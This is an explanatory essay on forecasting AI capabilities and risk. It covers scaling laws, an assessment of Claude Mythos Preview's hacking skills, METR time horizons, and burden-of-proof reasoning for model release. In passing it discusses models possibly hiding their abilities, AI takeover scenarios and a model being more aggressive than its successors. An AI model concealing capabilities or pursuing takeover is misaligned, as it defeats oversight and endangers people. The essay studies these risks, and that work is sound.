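A developer usually trains a leading model only once. If 30% of training runs at some size would produce a dangerous ability, a single run would lack it 70% of the time, and another run at the same size could still have it. Nobody knows how often runs differ in this way at the scale of today's leading models, because nobody trains dozens of copies of one. In these experiments, larger models gave more consistent results.

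### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers can predict a model's average error much better than they can predict its abilities. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this error, called the loss, to the model's size and the amount of training data. The usual form is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data and the other letters are constants. *E* is the error that would remain however much of either a developer added.

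In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with between 4 million and 34 million weights. They could not see a law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but they got an accurate one with 256. They also cite evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss. But we cannot infer from this what those abilities will be, and an earlier study by Lourie and others found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

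Snell and colleagues tried to predict when a model would start to beat chance on a task, using only models that did no better than chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which lets weaker models succeed at the task. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models can succeed.

1. They took copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in its training.
2. They fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of data for the task, and found the loss at which performance began to rise for each amount.
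3. They fitted a curve to these points and extended it down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt. This gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

They then checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and all four were accurate. They also measured how far ahead the method worked by leaving out the more advanced copies. It could predict success on MMLU from models trained with 4.3 times less computing power than the first model that succeeded. The figure was 3.9 times for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

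Snell and colleagues describe this as far short of the thousandfold range that OpenAI reported for predicting abilities that had already begun to appear. They also tried a harder set of programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model that large to test the prediction.

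Forecasting a larger model's abilities by fine-tuning a smaller one requires good training examples, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks. If the fine-tuned model succeeds at such a task, the result is more than a forecast, because outsiders who can also fine-tune the model already have that ability.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it described the model's hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared that claim with the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separated finding software flaws from exploiting them, which means writing code that uses a known flaw to break in.

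Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A defender who had planned by that trend would have expected to have until about November 2026 to prepare for models at Mythos Preview's level.

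Some people had thought the two models were about equal. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because some tests had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored close to the maximum on many older benchmarks. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap between them.

All-or-nothing scores make the change look more dramatic. In one simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10. But a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The index is better evidence of a jump because it draws on many tests.

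The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws on record at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This rise coincided with Mythos Preview's release, but also with a programme that included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise could have come from more searching. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

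Whether this counts as emergence depends on how the word is defined. Mythos Preview reached its level of skill earlier than the trend predicted, but smaller models already had some of the same ability. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time that had passed, though he thinks being able to make models larger again is effectively a break in itself. Epoch AI's trend runs over calendar time, so it cannot show how much of the jump came from size and how much from better training.

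### How to reason from one size to the next

A smooth loss curve can be used to predict roughly what loss a larger model will have if it is trained in the same way, but not to rule out abilities that smaller models lack. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change on one token in 10,000 barely affects it, as the calculation about neurons showed. The curve also describes only pre-training, so it leaves out whatever the model gains from later reinforcement learning, tools or better prompts.

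Tests need to be closer together if success at a dangerous task could rise quickly between them. The table shows what would happen if that success followed the curve fitted to GPT-3's addition scores.

| Success rate at the last test | After doubling in size | After growing 4 times | After growing 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 7% | 21% | 46% |
| 8% | 23% | 42% | 66% |

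If a developer tests only after a tenfold increase in model size, roughly the gap between the two largest PaLM models, the success rate could rise from almost zero to one in three between tests. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so the computing power used to train them grew in proportion to their size. On its worst task, Snell and colleagues' method worked only 1.9 times ahead in computing power, which suggests testing at least every time computing power doubles. Developers can do this without training extra models by testing saved copies of one model as it trains. They should also test again whenever they add a tool or a new way of prompting, since either can raise the success rate even if the model doesn't grow.

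The tests have to be large enough to detect rare successes. By the counting rule given earlier, detecting a true success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. Even frequent testing would miss some jumps like those Baherwani and colleagues found, which happened within less than 1% of a training run. A harmful project that combines many skills may improve more gradually than any one of them, unless only one necessary skill is missing.

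A claim that an ability appeared suddenly also needs checking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether the jump remains when the scoring rule or prompt changes, whether it appears when easy and hard questions are scored separately, and whether something changed inside the model. The same checks are useful when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability and will continue to lack it.

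Calling an ability emergent does not explain it. The statement that arithmetic emerged at 13 billion weights only identifies the model size at which performance rose. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases in which a network has formed a new and simpler internal description of its subject, much as fluid dynamics describes water by its pressure and volume without following each molecule. They think the Othello network's internal representation of the board may be an example, but consider the evidence incomplete. They also point out that nobody would call it emergence when a computer program suddenly starts working because someone added its last missing loop.

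This definition is useful for science because it focuses on what changed inside the network. It is too narrow for deciding what is dangerous, since a model could also do harm with a clumsy collection of rules. Knowing a specific cause, such as a missing attention pattern or an unsuitable prompt, is more useful to a developer because it helps them decide what to test next.

Even if abilities can appear suddenly, that is not evidence that any particular ability is about to appear. In 2022 Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models did no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but warned that some abilities might never emerge and others might level off before becoming useful. The fear that the next model will be able to design a new pathogen is much better founded if fine-tuned versions of the current model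 have begun to succeed at parts of the task.

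## Do the weaknesses of today's models show that the next ones will be safe?

Language models still make mistakes that a child would not make. Some people conclude from this that nobody needs to worry about the models or their successors:

1. Today's language models fail at simple things.
2. So they are too weak to do serious harm.
3. So the next ones will be too weak as well.

The step from 1 to 2 treats uneven ability as low ability. The step from 2 to 3 needs the further premise that the weakness will last.

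### Uneven ability is not low ability

METR compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It times human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for a task, *s* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who saw only the tasks it always failed would have concluded that it couldn't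 do two-hour tasks.

Later models are also uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

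OpenAI found similarly mixed results in its own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of them, including the two that led its index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

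A weakness is reassuring only if causing the harm requires the ability the model lacks. Miscounting the letters in "strawberry", for example, has no bearing on whether a model could replace a leading weapons specialist or break into a badly defended company. Poor judgement is a good reason to doubt the first, and Anthropic cites it as one. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the second, because the model can see at once whether an attempt to break in has worked.

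Some frontier models have broken into real organisations. In 2020 it was reasonable to think that language models were too weak to do much harm except through words, but this is no longer true of frontier models.

### Is there a limit that models cannot cross?

For the dangers that developers still judge absent, the question is whether the next model will lack the ability too. One reason to think so would be a limit built into the design. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, compares this idea to reaching the moon. A taller tower gets you closer and a balloon gets you closer still, but physics explains why neither will ever arrive. Carlini knows of no such law for language models. People instead propose lines that they expect models never to cross, and he lists several that models had already partly crossed by March 2025:

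- Models could not learn from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 solved puzzles from fewer than four, though at great expense.
- Models could not do better than their training data. A model trained on chess games by weak players played better than any of them.
- Models could not reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead. They can if they write the steps down.

Carlini still suspected that something fundamental would stop language models from improving exponentially, but admitted he had no idea what it was. He asked anyone who believed in a limit to name it in advance and agree to change their mind if a model crossed it.

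The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, gives a better argument, which needs no fixed limit. He sets out the case for expecting great things of larger models in four steps:

1. More data and computing power will keep lowering the prediction error.
2. The error could fall until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities.
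4. The abilities will arrive soon enough to matter.

He accepted the first three steps but rejected the last. He argued that most of the abilities people care about might depend on removing the final sliver of error, which could take vastly more computing power than anyone will ever have. His evidence was that GPT-3, prompted with examples, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. He thought greater size mainly made existing strengths more reliable, and that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal".

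The main problem with this evidence is the argument he makes at length in the same essay, that prompts greatly underestimate what a model knows. Comparing a prompted GPT-3 with a fine-tuned BERT therefore cannot show how little the extra size added. He acknowledged this, and he no longer fully endorsed the draft by the time he published it in November 2021.

He was also writing only about size. Much of the later improvement in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning. He could therefore be partly right about size and still be wrong about the next model, because developers can change how they train it.

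### Has progress levelled off?

A weakness might also last if progress plateaued, and in early 2025 there was some evidence of a plateau. Carlini noted that GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Progress that relies on rapidly growing spending can stop when the funding is cut. Carlini compared AI with the American space programme, which put people on the moon after its budget grew about fortyfold in seven years. The budget then fell by half within another five years. Someone who extended the trend in the 1960s would have expected a moon base.

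Measurements since then show no such stop. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons in March 2025, found that the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes and that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about six hours by November 2026. METR's updated figure of a working week is more than six times as long, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

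*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. Faisal gives the doubling time in November 2026 as 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. So the slowdown has not happened yet, though it could still come in 2027.

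Pre-training has not stalled either. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures showing that an unreleased model had reached a new low of 0.732 on a key pre-training measure. He warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

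The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some earlier progress less impressive, but not the progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

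The best recent case against these trends is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, whereas real work is messier. Naam compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating METR's measure to the best models of September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's real figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

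Some of this gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them. The choice of 80% also matters, because the OpenAI agents that so rarely meet that standard still completed nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours. An attacker who can easily retry doesn't need the high reliability that a company would need to hand its research over to agents.

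Naam gives good reasons to doubt that models will soon replace researchers, but his figures show slower growth, not a plateau. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. It warned that other work might not have sped up as much, but success at breaking into a computer is just as easy to check.

### A missing ingredient

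Models might instead keep improving at what they do well and never acquire some ability that matters more. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, holds that language models will stop short of "transformative AI", meaning AI that radically changes the world. In June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". Chess engines will never take over the world, even though they show no sign of a plateau and each version of Stockfish beats the last.

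Byrnes doesn't share most of his reasons, so others can't evaluate them. He fears that if he is right, sharing them would help people build dangerous AI. *A Bear Case* (2025) similarly predicted that progress would be steady but that no known method would lead to human-level general intelligence. Sceptics often suggest that the missing ability is learning continually after training, or grasping a new idea from a few examples.

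Byrnes strongly rejects the conclusion that AI is therefore safe. If language models lack something important, developers can add it or build another kind of system, and he sees no reason to expect that system to be better for humanity. He thinks ten or twenty years would be more than enough time to invent and scale up new techniques. The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that the delay would be much shorter, because laboratories already have proposals for new methods and would spend a few confused months trying them out if the current one stopped working.

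It is also risky to base a safety argument on one missing ability. If models fail at many things because they cannot learn on the job, an advance in learning could remove many of those weaknesses at once. The argument would still be useful for a limited time, because a developer with good evidence that nobody had solved learning on the job could reasonably expect the next release to share the weakness.

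### What people predicted, and what happened

Many people have misjudged what AI would be able to do, some expecting too little and others too much. Carlini admits that he underestimated language models, which he long saw as toys. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made the opposite mistake in the 1970s, when he predicted a machine with average human intelligence within eight years.

The most useful predictions give a number and a date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra also noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In March she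 raised her prediction to over 100 hours.

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Geoffrey Hinton: AI would replace radiologists by 2021 | It still had not by 2025 |
| About 2021 | Carlini: training on next-token prediction would not give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs | Models went on to write whole programs |
| 2021 | nostalgebraist: little would come of larger models' abstract reasoning | Models won gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad |
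| March 2025 | Dario Amodei: AI would write 90% of code within six months | It did at Anthropic and some other companies, by his account, but not in general |
| January 2026 | Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | About a working week by November |
| March 2026 | Cotra: a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year | About a working week by November |

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, it met this target. The intern can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

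This list is not a random sample, since people remember striking mistakes, but the errors follow a pattern. People who said that models would never do a certain task were often wrong within a few years, while those who expected AI to take over a whole job were often too early. Uneven ability would explain both errors, because a job contains many tasks, and a few that AI does badly can keep a person in it. A present weakness is therefore likely to last longer if the danger resembles a job, such as running a weapons programme, than if it resembles a task, such as exploiting a known software flaw.

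Benchmarks that target models' weaknesses give a less selective record. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles, but the best models scored under 1%. The early scores below come from the papers that introduced each test, and the later ones come from Anthropic and from Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models.

| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
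|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning puzzles) | 3%, OpenAI's o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 8%, early 2025 | 74.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 with tools |

The scores exaggerate how much general ability has grown, because developers can train models for a test once they know about it, and part of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the use of tools. But the scores do show that weaknesses chosen for being hard to overcome can largely disappear in eight to eighteen months, so any safety argument that relies on such weaknesses needs regular checks that they still exist.

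### Does good behaviour carry forward?

Some people are reassured more by language models' behavior than by their weaknesses. The models mostly follow instructions and show no obvious wish to harm anyone, so their successors might do the same. According to an influential argument from 2023, current AI provides almost no evidence about whether they will. The classic fear is about systems that, like people, can make private plans and pursue goals in the world. Finding no hidden planner inside a language model would show that the model is not such a system, without showing that such a system would be safe.

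On this view, the limits that make language models safe also keep them from doing original science, and developers are working hard to remove those limits. A researcher who correctly concluded that language models are safe might later make a small design change that removes the reason for that conclusion, and still believe the models are safe.

Critics replied with a thought experiment. Suppose people fear an invasion by intelligent aliens, and scientists capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is as clever as a chimpanzee. They train it to follow instructions and summarise novels. The critics argued that this would surely be some evidence about the aliens. The defence was that a tribe might adopt a puppy from a nearby city and find it loyal, but the puppy's loyalty would not be evidence about whether the city's rulers planned to take the tribe's land.

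The two animal comparisons lead to opposite conclusions because each assumes a different connection. The puppy's loyalty and the rulers' plans have different causes, whereas successive language models share much of their data, training methods and developers. One critic argued that any such analogy needs a shared cause, and this applies equally to reasoning from people to future AI. So evidence about behaviour should carry over to the extent that its causes stay the same.

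Good behaviour in today's models is also stronger evidence about the next ones if a bad training method would show its faults early. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's method will produce a dangerous model at the next scale. If such a method would have a 50% chance of causing visible trouble in today's models, good behaviour now lowers the 20% to about 11%, by the formula for clean tests given earlier. If trouble appears only once a model can hide its plans, the chance of seeing it now might be 5%, and good behaviour would lower the 20% only to about 19%.

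"Nearly no data" is therefore too strong as a general claim, and its author conceded that the wording may have gone too far. Researchers can also get evidence from current models by deliberately training some to misbehave and studying which countermeasures work. Another critic suggested that powerful agents might still be unable to plan much without writing their plans down, in which case people could read the plans and many of today's safety methods would still work. But this critic put the chance of AI that could automate research and still have that limit at only about 15%.

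The argument was too optimistic in another respect. Its author thought language models could grow a thousandfold without threatening human survival, provided that developers kept the training methods of the time. Developers have since changed their methods and now use reinforcement learning on long tasks to make models better agents. Even someone who accepted that reassurance in 2023 should therefore not apply it to the models of 2026.

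Today's models have not always behaved well, either. Mythos 5 was more aggressive than the models that followed it. If a tendency can change that much from one model to the next, good behaviour in one model is only limited assurance that its successor will behave well.

### A 0.4% chance of catastrophe?

When GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 were the newest models, one attempt to put a number on the next generation's risk began by agreeing that GPT-6 and Claude 5 would probably be safe. It then listed four ways in which that judgement could be wrong:

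1. The scaling trend might break, and the next model might be much more capable than expected.
2. Current models might be hiding their abilities.
3. A takeover might require less ability than people think.
4. Something that nobody had thought of might go wrong.

According to the argument, nobody can be more than 99.9% confident that any one of these is false, so each has at least a 0.1% chance of being true. Together, they give at least a 0.4% chance that the next model sets humanity on an unavoidable path to extinction.

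Adding the four probabilities is nearly right if the errors are independent, since the chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.3994%. But the errors may occur together. For example, models that hide their abilities would also make the measured trend misleading. If all four errors always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be 0.1%.

The larger problem is that an error is not a catastrophe. A model could be far more capable than the trend predicted and still be unable to take over the world. It could also be able to do so and have no tendency to try, or it could try and fail. The calculation needs another factor for each error:

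P(catastrophe from an error) = P(error) × P(catastrophe | error)

The figure of 0.4% assumes that the second factor is 1, meaning that any error would lead to catastrophe. If each error had a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the total would be about 0.04%, and with a 1% chance, about 0.004%. If the errors are instead defined as mistakes large enough to cause extinction, it is no longer obvious that each has a probability of at least 0.1%.

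The figure of 0.1% also comes from a general rule about human overconfidence, not from evidence about language models. If the rule is applied mechanically, anyone can raise the total by listing more errors. Splitting each of the four errors into ten more specific ones would give a total of 4%, even though nothing about the models had changed. The fourth item is the easiest to defend, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave, but it also needs the second factor.

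Evidence on the scaling trend suggests that 0.1% is much too low a probability for an error of ordinary size. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, and Cotra's January forecast looked too low within weeks. Errors like these are common, but nobody has measured how often an error is large enough to matter for human survival.

The calculation shows that extending a trend line, with no other evidence, could not establish that the risk was below 0.1%, though it does not establish that the risk was at least 0.4%. Some readers objected that the calculation left out memory and other software around the models, which could add abilities that the trend for bare models misses.

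The models in question have since come out as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and neither has caused a catastrophe. This hardly tests the estimate, because a 0.4% risk of catastrophe means a 99.6% chance of this outcome. By the counting rule used earlier, it would take about 750 harmless generations to show that the risk per generation is below 0.4%, even if every generation carried the same risk.

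The evidence about what these models can do is more informative. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, so general weakness is not a reason to call its successors safe. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results can be checked, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. This weakness bears directly on one route to catastrophe, in which a model rapidly improves its successors, but OpenAI has set a target date for removing the weakness.

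## Who should bear the burden of proof when safety cannot be shown?

METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. That judgment doesn't settle whether the model should be released. Two people could agree that the chance is 2% and still disagree about release, because one thinks withholding a useful model is the worse mistake and the other thinks releasing a dangerous one is. More tests might change the 2% estimate, but they can't determine how low the chance needs to be.

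### Why the proof required depends on the cost of being wrong

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how harmful a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

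Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes how it affects tests of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Industry pays for unnecessary regulation when a test makes dioxins look more harmful than they are (a false positive), and people fall ill when it makes them look safer (a false negative). With a given experiment, scientists can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Reducing both takes a better experiment, and in the 1990s a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

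Developers of language models can make the same two errors. If they wrongly treat a model as dangerous, their safeguards may block legitimate questions from biologists. If they wrongly treat it as safe, it may help someone kill thousands of people. Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models could help novices make weapons, accepting a higher chance of the first error to reduce the chance of the second.

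Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should only report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and should leave decisions to the people who will act on them. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. Declaring the whole batch safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly, so the scientist should give both of them the probability and let each decide.

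Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either.

Douglas replies more practically that values affect the number before anyone reports it. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxins for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers that year and again in 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation as a result of that review. Dioxins will look safer if a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless than if they are all counted as cancer. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would not have solved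 this, because the higher doses caused liver damage visible on the slides.

People who evaluate language models make similar choices, such as how many days to spend on elicitation and whether to fail a weapon plan with one wrong quantity. A regulator who receives only the final score can't correct for these choices.

Some philosophers still side with Jeffrey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Gregor Betz argues that scientists can largely avoid value judgements if they express their uncertainty carefully enough. Hatchwell offers a renewed defence of Jeffrey's view in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Expressing uncertainty carefully would certainly improve on a bare verdict of "low risk". But this advice assumes that one person estimates the probability and another decides what to do about it. An AI company usually does both, and it earns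 money if it decides to release the model.

### The break-even probability

The simplest rule for deciding on a precaution compares its cost with the harm it would prevent. If the harm would cost *H* and has probability *p*, and a precaution costing *C* would prevent it completely, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *H* > *C*

The break-even probability is therefore *C*/*H*. If the harm is 1,000 times as great as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. Jeffrey applied the same calculation to Socrates's argument that people should seek knowledge even if they might never find any. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking makes sense even if the chance of success is as low as 0.1%.

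Few precautions prevent a harm completely, and many mean giving up some benefits. If a precaution prevents only a fraction *e* of the expected harm and means giving up benefits worth *B*, the break-even probability becomes (*C* + *B*) / (*e* × *H*). The table shows how this changes the 0.1% figure.

| Precaution, for a harm 1,000 times its direct cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Prevents all of the harm | 0.1% |
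| Prevents a quarter of the harm | 0.4% |
| Prevents all of it, but gives up benefits worth nine times the direct cost | 1% |
| Prevents a quarter of it and gives up the same benefits | 4% |

People who agree about how dangerous a model is can still disagree about whether to release it, because they disagree about how much harm withholding it would prevent. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing the harm, and withholding it would give up the benefits in the table. Someone who thinks withholding it would prevent the harm should want the company to withhold it, because 2% is above the 1% threshold. Someone who expects a rival to release an equally capable model within months might think withholding it would prevent only a quarter of the harm. That raises the threshold to 4%, so this person should want the company to release the model.

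A developer can also pay for a test before deciding whether to release a model. Suppose restricting the model costs 1, the harm would cost 1,000 and its probability is 0.2%. Releasing the model has an expected cost of 2, so restricting it is better. But suppose a test that costs 0.1 would detect the danger 95% of the time and never give a false alarm. Testing the model and releasing it only after a clean result has an expected cost of about 0.2, because a dangerous model would be released in only one case in 10,000. If the test would detect the danger only 10% of the time, a clean result would lower the probability only to about 0.18%. That is still above the break-even point of 0.1%, so the developer should restrict the model without paying for the test.

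Under the rule, a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death. Many people would give up more to avoid the chance of 1,000 deaths, especially if society could not recover from the harm, so their break-even probability is lower than the one in the table.

### Two standards of proof

Laws and company policies usually replace these calculations with a default. The default either lets a developer proceed unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous, or requires the developer to restrict the model unless it can rule the danger out. These two defaults lead to different decisions only when the evidence neither shows danger nor rules it out, which is now common with frontier models.

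Each standard suits only harms of a certain severity relative to the restriction. If showing danger means establishing a probability of at least 95%, a developer could release a model with a 94% chance of causing the harm. By the break-even rule, that is reasonable only if the harm would be at most about 1.06 times as bad as the restriction, so this standard is far too lax for deciding whether a chatbot might cause a pandemic. If ruling danger out means getting the probability below 0.1%, the standard suits harms about 1,000 times as bad as the restriction. That is far too strict for deciding whether a chatbot might give embarrassing answers.

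*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti notes that a model which can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. A high score on a biology test therefore won't be enough to justify a restriction if policymakers have to prove danger, but it may be enough to keep one in place if developers have to prove safety.

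The second standard, which forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe, is a strong form of the precautionary principle. At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments endorsed a weaker form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The weaker form is compatible with the break-even rule. Critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that the strong form would forbid precautions too, since they also carry risks. For example, withholding a model that is good at finding software flaws could leave a flaw in a hospital's software that a criminal later finds by other means.

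Jeffrey made a related criticism of the minimax rule, which is to choose whatever makes the worst possible outcome least bad. He called it "an unprofitable extreme of caution", because it amounts to planning as if nature wanted to hurt us. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that nobody had explained when. Plausibly, it makes more sense against a real opponent, such as a terrorist who would look for the most harmful use of a language model, than against a hazard like dioxins, which don't target the people they would harm most.

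### How other industries divide the burden

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants put most of the burden of proof on companies but don't require proof that nothing can go wrong.

A drug company has to show in trials that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated disease and dose. Regulators then watch for side effects that the trials were too small to reveal, and they need their own evidence to withdraw the drug. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, they also have to weigh the deaths of patients who take a drug wrongly judged safe against the deaths of patients wrongly denied a good treatment.

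An aircraft manufacturer has to show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which in practice means it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 100,000 years to log that many hours, so engineers combine tests of individual parts with an analysis of how the parts could fail together. The operator of a nuclear plant has to justify the plant's safety before building it and again before running it.

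The law can place the burden of proof on the government instead of on companies. In the United States, companies can sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the government must show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale.

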